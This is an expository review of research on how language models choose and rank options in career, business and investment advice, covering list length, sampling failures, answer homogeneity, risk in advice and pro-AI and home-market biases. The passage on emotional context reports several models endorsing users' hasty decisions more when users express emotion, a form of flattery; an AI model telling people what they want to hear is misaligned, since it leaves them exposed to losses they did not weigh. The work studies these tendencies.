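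### Short lists

Chatbots often seem to offer three to five suggestions. This may come from the example answers and ratings used in tuning, though this is a guess. There is clearer evidence that models differ in how readily they write lists. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 responses, 132 offered several metaphors to choose from instead of one, and most of those 132 came from five of the models.

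Shorter lists leave out more options. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, GPT-4o covered about 48% of the valid answers to simple questions when it could give up to 10 answers, and about 90% when it could give up to 50. Few people want 50 career suggestions, but these results suggest that an option missing from a short list might have appeared in a longer one.

The effect on risk depends on which options come first. In the five-option example, where A is the safest and E the riskiest, suppose the model stops after three options and the person would choose D from the full list. If cautious options are the most familiar, the model lists A, B and C, and the person takes C. If bold options are the most familiar, it lists C, D and E, and the person still takes D. The three-item limit therefore harms this person only when it cuts off the bold options. A more cautious person, who would choose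 B from the full list, is harmed only by the second list, which leaves B out.

### Earlier items and the failure to sample

A model produces each item in a list from the text so far, including the items already listed, so five suggestions in one answer may differ from one suggestion from each of five separate conversations. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin distinguish between these two ways of getting several answers from a model.

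A language model can choose some options far more often than it is asked to. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then made 200 separate calls. It answered A every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, could not fix this, because some targets would have needed a temperature of about 17 and the highest available was 2.

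Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they have nothing in common. Across five tasks of this kind, separate calls had an average error of 0.52. When GPT-4o wrote a list of example draws in a single answer, the error fell to 0.03. The model has earlier draws to count only when it writes them all in one answer.

In those tasks, the prompt stated the distribution. In a harder test, which used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, the model had to supply the distribution itself. Its error against the real survey results was 0.46 when it answered once for each of 100 invented respondents, but 0.22 when it described the whole distribution in one answer. The model evidently had information about less common answers, but it seldom gave those answers when responding for one person at a time.

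Tuning made the models worse at sampling, which the base models already did poorly. In OLMo 2, whose developers released the model at every stage of training, the error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning, and 0.442 after a last stage that rewards answers a computer can check. In another model family, further training on ordinary text and code did not raise the error.

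If the evening course is best for the career changer, an AI adviser should recommend it in every conversation. The same consistency is a problem when the AI lists options, because it may never suggest retraining full-time even if it can report that some people in this position do.

It is less clear how earlier items change the risk of later ones. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls, so ruling out one common answer mostly produced another. A list might develop in the same way, with each new item being the most familiar option not yet mentioned. After two cautious suggestions, the next could plausibly be another cautious one or a bold one added for contrast, and experiments with numbers cannot show which is more common.

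### The dispute over homogeneity

Researchers disagree about how uniform models' open-ended answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave many models 100 real user requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the answers by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

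For comparison, pairs of answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues, in their reanalysis of September 2026, argue that this baseline is too low, since any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They instead measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so an effect remained, but it was much smaller than the first comparison had suggested.

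"Resign now" and "whatever you do, don't resign" could have similar embeddings because both pieces of advice discuss the same job, savings and spouse, even though they expose the household to very different losses. A high similarity score between answers therefore does not show that an AI keeps proposing the same options.

The reanalysis still found that one metaphor dominated. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new metaphors and in 90.2% of those from 43 of the original models. But Schaeffer and colleagues rejected the description of the answers as two clusters, "river" and "weaver". They found one dominant idea and many rare ones, which is more hopeful for anyone trying to recover missing options, since the models already produce the rare ideas.

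Jiang and colleagues had tried one alternative way for the model to choose words, found that most answers were still alike, and concluded that the remedy had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues questioned that conclusion. They tried five new wordings of the request, and all of them raised the measured variety. With the best wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. Rewording a request for career advice might therefore produce fresher phrasing and fewer repeats of the most common suggestion without adding a new course of action.

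The two sides are now closer. In the current text of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues call the unrelated pairs a reference for the scale of similarity, not a matched baseline. They also say that methods applied while a model is in use are an important part of the solution, but they still want training to change so that users don't have to find the right prompt themselves.

Neither study compared models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) did, using 23 models, 13 languages and 390 prompts that volunteers had already answered. Repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and that gap was smaller but still present in every language except Basque,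 where people's answers were more alike. The gap between repeated answers from one model and people's answers also appeared when similarity was measured without embeddings, by overlapping strings of letters. However, each prompt had only about three human answers. The results suggest that a user is more likely to get different ideas from a second model than from asking the same one again, though the second model's answer will probably still be closer to the first's than another person's would be.

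Models differ in how varied their answers are, and further training can change this. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two human answers match. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means that its answers are more varied than people's. On survey questions, three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the measure was how similar the solutions were, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied and others too uniform. Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

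They also proved that the two chances differ by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that imitates the human distribution closely enough must therefore have about as much variety as people do. Matching human variety may not be the right goal for advice, though. If most people in the career changer's position overlook the training grant, a model with exactly human variety will usually overlook it too.

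### Why a narrow list can still be a risky one

A model that gives conventional answers with little variety can still give risky advice, because variety measures how far apart the options are, not how risky they are. In the five-option example, the standard deviations average 10, in thousands of dollars. The lists {A, B} and {D, E} are equally narrow, but their standard deviations average 2.5 and 17.5. The tilt is the average risk of the listed options minus that of the reference set. If all five options form the reference set, the tilt is −7.5 for the first list and +7.5 for the second. The person takes B from the first list and D from the second, and D has three times the standard deviation of B.

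A wide list isn't necessarily safer. The list {A, E} covers the whole range and has no tilt, yet it led the person to take E.

Options on different subjects can also carry similar risks. Suppose an AI suggests that someone with modest savings open a café, buy a flat to let with borrowed money, or invest in a friend's company. All three could cost the person most of what they have, even though the embeddings of the three suggestions would probably be quite different and the person might be pleased with the range. Measuring how much models' answers resemble each other therefore doesn't measure how risky their advice is.

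## Which courses of action models propose in open-ended advice

The career changer in Fish and colleagues' collection asked something close to a yes-or-no question about whether to start again in a new field. The reply that proposed "a controlled experiment" added a third course of action. Trying out the new field first risks only the cost of the trial, while committing at once risks the whole cost of the training and perhaps a salary. Several studies from 2026 examined what models advise in open-ended cases like this, but none measured how risky the listed options were, so working out which stage their results describe takes some care.

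### Advice on people's own dilemmas

Fish and colleagues tested 54 models that six companies released between January 2025 and July 2026. They kept 29 for the main analysis and dropped those that scored below 95% on standard questions about choice under risk or gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions. They also recruited 840 people and kept 547, after removing those who failed attention or comprehension checks or seemed to have used AI to write their text.

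There were three kinds of test. The first was a survey of 30 questions, such as how likely the respondent would be to take a skydiving class, with answers from 1 to 7. The second was a set of lottery questions that offered a gamble or a sure payment. For the third, 254 of the people each wrote two dilemmas from their own lives, and every model answered all 508 three times. The other 293 people answered four dilemmas each.

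To score the written advice, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read two replies to the same dilemma and decide which gave the riskier advice, or whether they were about the same. They turned these verdicts into a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to rate players from the results of their games:

P(A's reply is the riskier) = 1 / (1 + exp(B's score − A's score))

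The scores ran from −0.74 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.65 for GPT-4.1. With a gap that large, the judge would find GPT-4.1's advice riskier than GPT-5.6 Sol's about 80% of the time, leaving ties aside. OpenAI's main models became more cautious over time, with scores falling from 0.65 for GPT-4.1 to −0.06 for GPT-5, −0.21 for GPT-5.2 and −0.44 for GPT-5.5. All seven Claude models scored above average.

A single verdict from this judge is not very reliable. The people who wrote the dilemmas also said which of two replies was riskier, and the judge gave exactly the same answer 66% of the time, compared with 39% expected by chance. Averaging over thousands of verdicts reduces such errors. Two other models, used as judges on part of the data, ranked the 29 models almost identically. This shows only that the judge models agree with each other, and people might still rank the 29 models differently.

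The models were slightly more risk-averse than the people and varied less. Their survey scores averaged 2.67 with a standard deviation of 0.31, while people's averaged 3.03 with a standard deviation of 0.72. But in small gambles, with a $10 prize, models gave up less than people did to avoid the gamble, an average of 1.8% of the prize against 4.1%. In the written advice, some of the wider variation among people is probably noise, because each person's score came from four replies and each model's from more than 1,500.

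People and models also rated pairs of replies, one from Grok 4.20 and one from the more cautious GPT-5.6 Terra. On a scale from −2 (strongly favouring Terra) to +2 (strongly favouring Grok), people averaged −0.45 and models −1.35. If the people who rate answers for preference tuning share this preference, tuning would make models more cautious. However, the replies may have differed in quality as well as risk.

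### What lottery choices can and cannot predict

Models' survey answers predicted the riskiness of their written advice better than their lottery choices did. The survey was also the better predictor of how models rated other models' replies, accounting for about 28% of the differences between models' ratings. Among people, the survey accounted for less than 2% of the differences in ratings, a small but detectable link, and it did not predict the riskiness of the advice they wrote for others.

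Five newer models that Fish and colleagues tested later roughly fit the same pattern. The pattern is only a tendency, since GPT-4.1 wrote the riskiest advice of the 29 models but scored below average on the survey.

Lotteries are a flawed test, partly because models often treat small gambles as arithmetic and pick the option with the higher average payment. Models differed more clearly when prizes were $1,000 or more, but these differences did not match the differences in their advice. Given a choice between a 1% chance of $10 million and a sure $30,000, Grok 4.20 took the gamble, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the sure payment. But when asked how likely they would be to go whitewater rafting at high water, Opus 5 answered 5 out of 7, close to Grok's 6, while Gemini answered 1. Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's scores may reflect both openness to new experiences and caution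 about money.

The survey predicted the models' written advice even though it did not require them to think of options. Lottery choices failed to predict the models' ratings, even though the options were fixed in the rating task too, where each model compared two finished replies. The weakness of the lottery tests therefore seems to lie more in their use of gambles for money than in fixed options as such.

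The study also does not separate which options a model lists from how it ranks them. The judge read whole replies, so a model could earn a high score by listing bolder options, choosing more boldly from the same options, or writing in a bolder tone. Tone probably explains little of the difference in scores, because the check that sorted each reply under one of two opposed labels ranked the models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.89. But the labels don't show whether a model proposed a new option. A suggestion to try the new field part-time would probably be labeled as keeping the job, just like advice against any change.

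### The user's attitude and mood

A model might match its advice to a person's willingness to take risks, either to suit their needs or to tell them what they want to hear. Fish and colleagues tested for this in 44,196 replies, using the two labels to record whether each reply recommended the riskier course. Models recommended the riskier course 3.2 percentage points more often when the person's survey score was one point higher, but the standard error was 2.4 percentage points, so the real effect could be zero. They recommended it 5.1 percentage points more often when their own score was one point higher, a statistically significant difference.

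This is weak evidence that the user's attitude makes no difference. The data are compatible with an effect of up to about 8 points, and they do not show that the user's score matters less than the model's. The models never saw the survey scores and could only have inferred the person's attitude from a short description of a dilemma. Fish and colleagues read the result as a reassuring sign that models were not just telling people what they wanted to hear. It is less reassuring for users, because a person who could not bear a loss may get the same advice as one who could.

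A user's emotion may have a clearer effect on models' advice than a stable attitude to risk. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) describes tests in which invented users announced hasty decisions. One was a 29-year-old office worker who planned to quit and write full-time, with about 500 followers, $75 a month from writing and six months of savings. The researchers kept the facts of each case the same and varied only whether the user expressed emotion. Five of the six commercial models were more likely to endorse the decision when the user did, while Claude Opus showed no significant change.

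Both results can be right, because these users asked for reassurance about a decision they had already made, while the people in Fish and colleagues' study described a dilemma. The emotional test also measured only whether models approved of the user's plan, and a reply could approve of the plan while listing safer alternatives.

### What happens when someone adds a compromise

A clearer way to study how the available options affect choices is to add an option and see what changes. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, using MoralAltDataset, a set of 307 moral dilemmas. About half come from film plots, and the rest are situations that an AI system might face at work. To each dilemma's two original options, the researchers added a compromise, which keeps something important from both sides, and a "reframed" alternative,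 which changes the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the original options overlooked. People and 15 models chose from the two original options and, in a separate experiment, from all four.

Once the alternatives were available, people and most models chose the compromise most often. For people, this may partly reflect the compromise effect, the tendency to choose an option more often when it lies in the middle of those shown. In dilemmas about safety and security, however, the alternatives were rarely chosen.

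The models' choices depended heavily on who had written the alternatives, but people's choices hardly did. The table shows the share of dilemmas in which each group chose either the compromise or the reframed alternative.

| Who chose | Alternatives written by people | Alternatives written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Other closed models | 45.4% | 86.1% |
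| Open-weight models | 34.5% | 75.1% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

Two of the four options are alternatives, so random choice would select an alternative 50% of the time. The models chose human-written alternatives less often than that and GPT-5's far more often. The gap was nearly as large for other companies' models as for GPT-5, so GPT-5's bias toward its own alternatives cannot explain most of it.

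Choi and colleagues point out that the comparison is only descriptive, because the two kinds of alternatives belong to different dilemmas. People wrote alternatives for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. GPT-5's dilemmas may have been easier to resolve with a compromise, although people's steady choice rates make this less likely to be the full explanation. The models may also prefer text in a style like their own. GPT-5 had written or reworded the two original options in every dilemma, so the human-written alternatives were the only options in a different style. To separate these explanations, researchers would need both kinds of alternatives for the same dilemmas.

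In another test, Choi and colleagues had 61 people compare pairs of alternatives for the same dilemmas. Human-written compromises won 29% of their comparisons, while those from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 won 57% or 58%. This suggests that models can write attractive middle options. GPT-5's reframed alternatives won 68% of comparisons overall, against 24% for those written by people, but the two were nearly level on feasibility, at 44% and 43%. A user could therefore be drawn to an option that is no easier to carry out than one they would have thought of themselves.

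The wording of the question also matters. The main prompt told models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and likely to help resolve the conflict, and the last criterion favours a compromise. When Choi and colleagues removed the criteria, all 12 models they retested chose the alternatives less often. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, dropped from 66% to 53%, and eight models fell below 50%. So models choose compromises partly because they are asked to settle a conflict.

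These dilemmas are about competing values, and the study did not measure how much risk each option carried. A compromise between telling a secret and keeping it might expose the people involved to more danger than either choice. The study shows that adding an option can change what models recommend, but not whether the change makes the advice safer.

### Fashionable answers

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina asked seven leading models to choose between opposed business strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth. They varied the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates, and the wording of the question. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports 15,000 simulations. The models mostly made the same choices whatever the company's circumstances. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice.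 They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina says this is because the models prefer popular management ideas to reasoning about the particular case.

The University of Duisburg-Essen's research summary, *AI Strategy Consulting*, reports that nearly all the models favoured unique products over low costs, and using AI to assist workers over using it to replace them. They also favoured long-term plans, even where a company might need short-term measures to survive. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced these preferences only modestly. The models differed on whether to explore new business or make the most of existing business, perhaps the choice most closely related to risk. ChatGPT tended towards exploring, while others leaned more towards existing strengths.

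The same advice can expose two companies to very different risks. A five-year investment that pays nothing until the end may be safe for a conglomerate with large reserves but could bankrupt a start-up with six months of cash. A model that recommends it to both isn't consistently bold or cautious.

The researchers offered two options each time, so these results mainly show how models rank options. Cases where models could avoid the choice provide more evidence about the options they generate. The University of Duisburg-Essen reports that models often recommended doing both, such as offering a distinctive product while also competing on cost, and calls this the "hybrid trap". Rogelberg says that ChatGPT "sometimes" did so. It is therefore unclear how frequently models recommended hybrids. A forced choice would hide these recommendations, much as the two labels hide trial periods in career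 advice.

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations about what to study, which career to pursue, what kind of company to start or where to invest. They used 20 questions, each in five wordings. AI-related options appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when they did, with an average position of 1.23. They were in nearly every list about study and start-ups, 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists. The investment lists covered sectors and themes, not whole portfolios.

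Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias, because there is no authoritative reference list to show how often AI should appear. Their questions all asked for the "top", "best" or currently most promising options, and such wording makes models recommend AI more often. Someone who asked for a secure career might get a different list. Still, a five-item list with AI in first place has only four places for other options.

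They found clearer evidence of bias in models' salary estimates. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.2%, although in the records AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches. Like mistaken odds, this kind of error affects the ranking stage and can make a risk-neutral adviser look bold.

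Trabelsi and colleagues did not measure risk, and a job in AI could be safer or riskier than the alternatives. The more general danger is that a person follows similar advice in several parts of life. Suppose someone's career and savings each have a standard deviation of $10,000. If the two are unrelated, the standard deviation of the total is about $14,000. If both depend on the AI industry and have a correlation of 0.8, it is about $19,000. Each recommendation might look reasonable on its own, and neither list of options would show the added risk.

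Models may also favour personal growth in everyday advice. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) compares models' choices across dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, and reports that they consistently put exploration and growth ahead of kindness and connection with others. This does not show that models favour bold career moves, because dilemmas in the career forum often set growth against security, and preferring growth to connection does not imply preferring it to security. Fish and colleagues found that models are slightly more cautious than people, which, if anything, suggests that they do not favour such moves.

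### When a staged or hybrid option reduces risk

How safe it is to follow advice to try something first, or to do a bit of both, depends on what the trial can reveal and what the person would have done otherwise. Suppose that full-time training costs the career changer $20,000 and has an even chance of leading to a career worth $60,000 more than the present one, so the person ends up either $40,000 ahead or $20,000 behind. A $2,000 trial correctly indicates 80% of the time whether the career will work out, and the person goes on to the training only if the trial goes well.

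The table compares this plan with others, in thousands of dollars. The last column shows certainty equivalents, calculated with the exact exponential version of the formula because the outcomes are lopsided.

| Plan | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Chance of losing 20 or more | Certainty equivalent at λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Train at once | 10 | 30 | 50% | −4.8 |
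| Trial that is right 80% of the time | 12 | 22 | 10% | 3.5 |
| Trial that is right 50% of the time | 3 | 21.8 | 25% | −4.5 |
| Trial, then train whatever it shows | 8 | 30 | 50% | −6.8 |

The information from the first trial raises the mean gain and cuts the chance of a large loss from 50% to 10%. A trial no more accurate than a coin toss reduces the standard deviation by almost as much, but only because the person gives up on the career half the time without good reason. If the person intends to train whatever happens, the trial delays the decision and costs $2,000.

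If the trial is right with probability q, its mean gain is 30q − 12, in thousands of dollars. This exceeds the $10,000 from training at once only when q is above about 73%. Even with a trial that is right 80% of the time, a risk-neutral person does better to start training at once if waiting reduces the value of the new career by more than $5,000, though a risk-averse person might still want the trial.

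Listing a staged option can also increase the risk a person takes. If the only options are staying and training immediately, a risk-neutral person trains and someone with λ = 0.04 stays. If the list also includes the informative trial, both choose it. The standard deviation of the first person's outcome falls from $30,000 to $22,000, while the second person's rises from zero to $22,000. The second person is still better off, by $3,500 in certainty equivalents. Advice to run a "controlled experiment" may therefore look cautious but lead a cautious user to take more risk.

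Hybrids differ from trials because the person pursues two aims at once, often with no point at which to drop one. Splitting resources reduces risk when each half can succeed on a smaller scale, as with two unrelated investments, but not when each aim needs a minimum commitment. Suppose a company has $10 million, and building a premium brand and becoming the cheapest producer each take at least $8 million. If it spends $5 million on each, it is certain to achieve neither. Because the outcome can't vary, its standard deviation is zero, which makes the hybrid the safest plan by that measure even though it has the highest chance of a bad outcome.

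The details of a staged proposal therefore matter more than its cautious tone. A useful proposal specifies what the career changer would try, for how long, and what result would justify paying for the full training. Without a date or a test, the default is to stay in the present job, since that is what happens if the person does nothing. The model will have added a third option, but the career changer may end up where advice to stay would have left them, less whatever they spent on the trial.

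## Which investments models propose

Nobody can list everything the career changer could do, or say exactly how risky each option is. Both tasks are easier when the person has $10,000 to invest. Exchanges and fund companies publish what they sell and its past prices, so a researcher can compile a reference set and calculate how much each investment's price has varied. But past variation is only a guide to future variation, and a list of securities leaves out other uses of the money, such as paying off a credit card.

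A model that proposes a portfolio chooses asset classes (broad kinds of investment such as shares, bonds and savings accounts), particular securities or funds within each class, and a weight for each one, which is the fraction of the money to put there. It often doesn't explain these choices. The asset classes and securities enter the option set at the option generation stage, and the weights come from ranking. The finished portfolio doesn't show whether the model considered and rejected a missing investment or never considered it.

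### Equal shares of equities, unequal risk

Suppose two advisers each tell a client to put 60% of their money in equities (company shares) and 40% in a savings account with a fixed return. One recommends a broad fund that holds thousands of companies. The other splits the 60% equally between three large technology companies. In this invented example, the standard deviation of yearly returns is 16% for the broad fund and 35% for each technology stock, and the correlation between any two of the stocks' returns is 0.6. An equal mix of the three stocks then has a standard deviation of 35% × √(1/3 + 2/3 × 0.6), or about 30%.

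| | Broad fund | Three technology stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Share in equities | 60% | 60% |
| Standard deviation of the equities | 16% | 30% |
| Standard deviation of the whole portfolio | 9.6% | 18% |
| Loss on $10,000 if the fund falls 30% and the stocks fall 60% | $1,800 | $3,600 |
| Effective number of holdings | 1.9 | 3.6 |

The technology portfolio is riskier than putting all the money in the broad fund, which would have a standard deviation of 16%. A researcher who records only the share invested in equities would see no difference between the two advisers.

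The last row shows that a common measure of concentration can rate the riskier portfolio as better diversified. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared weights, and *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) interprets one divided by the index as the effective number of holdings. The error arises because the index counts the broad fund as a single holding. To avoid it, researchers have to look at what each fund owns.

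The securities also affect what the weight should be. For an investor who uses the mean-variance formula, with returns written as fractions and γ (gamma) in place of λ, the best share of equities is

share = expected gain over savings / (γ × variance of the equities)

If equities are expected to earn 5 percentage points more than savings, 60% in the broad fund is right for someone with γ of about 3.3. If that person could buy only the three technology stocks, with the same expected gain, the best share would be 17%. An adviser who leaves out the broad fund and still recommends 60% therefore makes two mistakes. An observer who assumed that the client had freely chosen the technology portfolio would estimate γ at only 0.9.

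### Asset classes and the unmentioned sale

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, studied requests written by ordinary Americans. The 952 people who remained after screening had each described their finances and asked for advice on spending and on how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. GPT-5.2 answered in no more than 200 words.

The answers named many safe investments that people had not mentioned. High-yield savings accounts appeared in 59% of answers but 3.5% of requests, bonds in 55% of answers but 10% of requests, and US Treasury securities in 40% of answers but 1% of requests. In the March 2026 version of the study, Choukmhane and colleagues also found target-date funds, which move from shares to bonds as retirement approaches, in 17% of answers. International stocks appeared in 12%, individual stocks in 11% and cryptocurrencies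 in 10%.

These figures give only a rough indication of how often answers omit an option. An answer that recommends a world fund includes foreign shares without naming them, and an answer that warns against cryptocurrency still counts as mentioning it. The word limit must also have shortened some lists, and the survey instructions were to ask about stocks and safer options.

To estimate the long-term effect of such advice, the researchers simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Each year, every simulated person sent a request written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures updated. A second model turned GPT-5.2's advice into amounts for spending and for four types of asset. The recommended share of equities averaged about 65% and declined after about age 45. The survey respondents held an average of about 30%, and a third of them held no equities.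 So although the advice included many safe investments, following it every year would have increased most people's exposure to the stock market, while following it once would have raised the average equity share by only about 5 percentage points.

This part of the study mainly concerns portfolio weights. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.2's advice matched a moderate relative risk aversion of 5.3. Their measure of equities combines single stocks with broad funds. Combining them hides the difference in the invented example, but it probably does little harm here because single stocks made up only 2–3% of the wealth of the simulated people who held them.

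A less visible omission was that GPT-5.2 tended to advise people on where to put new savings, but not on whether to sell investments they already owned. If shares rise by 50%, a portfolio with 60% in equities and 40% in savings drifts to 69% in equities, and someone who still wants 60% has to sell some. Without advice to sell, the simulated portfolios drifted almost one for one with the market, about twice as much as an earlier study had found in real households. The drift persisted even when the researchers told the model exactly what the person owned. A user who followed this advice would take more risk after every boom, even though no single answer had recommended doing so.

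The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.2 also recommended a larger share of broad equity funds to men than to women. About a third of that gap remained when the researchers changed only the stated gender in otherwise identical requests. The gap in single stocks and cryptocurrency came entirely from differences in what men and women wrote.

### The securities that fill the equity share

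Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann provide more direct evidence about particular securities in *Biased echoes*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 and to give the name, ticker symbol and amount of each investment in a table. The hypothetical investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or many risks. They ran each combination ten times, which produced 270 portfolios. They then looked up the companies held by each recommended fund and compared the result with a Vanguard fund that covers the world's stock markets.

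US companies made up over 93% of the recommended equities but only 59% of the world fund. The portfolios also held about 5 percentage points more in technology than the fund did, and 8 more in consumer cyclical companies, which sell goods people buy more of when the economy is strong. More than half of the money went into single stocks or actively managed funds, whose managers try to beat the market. Up to 28% went into the three most traded stocks of the previous three months, compared with 9% in the world fund. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed much the same pattern.

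This comes close to a test against a reference set. Most of the shares missing from the lists were foreign. But the world fund contains only shares, so it is a poor standard for a cautious investor. Copilot put over 46% of such investors' money into government bond funds, which the researchers counted as sector concentration. A portfolio like that could vary much less in value than the world fund and still score as riskier. The "increased portfolio risks" in their results are higher concentration, trend chasing, active management and costs, which do not necessarily make a portfolio more volatile overall.

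ChatGPT seemed able to propose broad funds, but often didn't unless asked. When Winder and colleagues added a sentence telling it to avoid poor diversification, cluster risks and active management, the share in single stocks and active funds fell by more than 32 percentage points, and trend chasing fell to about the level of the world fund. US companies still made up about 80% of the equities. Asking ChatGPT to invest in a socially responsible way raised the share of active investments by more than 29 percentage points.

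Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, counted the names in about 475,000 answers by seven models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o recommended an average of 3.54 stocks per answer, and Microsoft made up 23.3% of all its stock recommendations. Microsoft therefore appeared in about 83% of its answers, while nearly every other listed company must have been missing from almost all of them. Every model gave Microsoft one of its three largest stock allocations, and six of the seven gave Apple one of their two largest.

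Zhi and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini index, which is zero when a model recommends every product equally often and approaches one when a few products receive nearly everything. The average for stocks was 0.95 by amount invested. Their version leaves out products that a model never named, so it can miss the most extreme omissions. A model that recommended only Apple and Microsoft, always in equal amounts, would score zero. It is therefore useful to also count the different stocks each model named, which ranged from 278 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2,961 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

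The models' proposals matched on Microsoft but differed on asset classes. When Zhi and colleagues asked for whole portfolios, GPT-4o put the most money in savings and GPT-3.5 Turbo the most in stocks, while Qwen-Plus put 65% in mutual funds. A user could get a cautious mix from one model and a risky one from another, with the same few companies in both.

Familiarity probably explains much of this. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models favour large companies, which people write about most. It also cites evidence that models trained in the US make overly optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms. Foreign shares may therefore be missing because the models do not generate them as options, not because the models rank them poorly. *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, an early test by Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, also found a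 preference for the home market, though the portfolios' past risk-adjusted returns matched those of a professionally managed one.

The models in *Biased echoes* relied heavily on single stocks, which seems to conflict with GPT-5.2's preference for broad funds. *Biased echoes* tested older models, and its request for ticker symbols may have encouraged them to name companies. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving current models the same request. Newer models may still lean towards technology, since AI appeared often in the investment lists that Trabelsi and colleagues collected.

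### How stated risk tolerance sets the weights

Other studies fix the options in advance, so they can show how models weigh investments but not which ones the models would have left out. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 a list of 20 products, including savings accounts, bonds, index funds and cryptocurrency. Each model built a portfolio for 1,000 invented clients, whose age, income, savings, debts and stated risk tolerance varied almost independently.

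Ross and Lo then trained simpler statistical models to predict each portfolio from the client's profile and measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions. For the share in equities, stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight with GPT-4o and 55% with the full GPT-5.4. Income contributed very little. Ross and Lo use the term "heuristic collapse" for cases where a decision that should depend on many facts is reduced to one or two of them.

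Relying on one fact can be reasonable. Whether the client had an education goal carried 84% of the weight in predicting GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts, but the menu included a college savings plan, which is mainly useful to people with that goal. The result for equities is more troubling, because age, savings and need for cash should all affect how much a person invests in them.

When Ross and Lo required the models to search the web first, the portfolios became more diversified, but those from the GPT-5.4 models also became more alike across clients. Current information may therefore make each portfolio more diverse while leading clients towards the same products.

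*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the stated tolerance itself is unreliable. A US survey had asked the same people about their willingness to take financial risks in 2007 and again in 2009, and 41% chose a different one of the four possible answers the second time. The researchers gave seven models the 2007 facts about 800 households, once with each of the four answers, and asked what percentage of the household's financial assets should be in stocks.

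Across the seven models, the recommended share changed by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, and by 24 to 35 points among households whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical request changed the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some people's attitudes may really have changed during the 2008 financial crisis, but the recommendations changed about as much for a separate set of answers collected six months apart with no crisis in between.

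Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much the advice should have moved. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.47, and the other facts in the profile explained 21% of the variation in answers. Under a standard theory of measurement error, the weight to put on the answer is

(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

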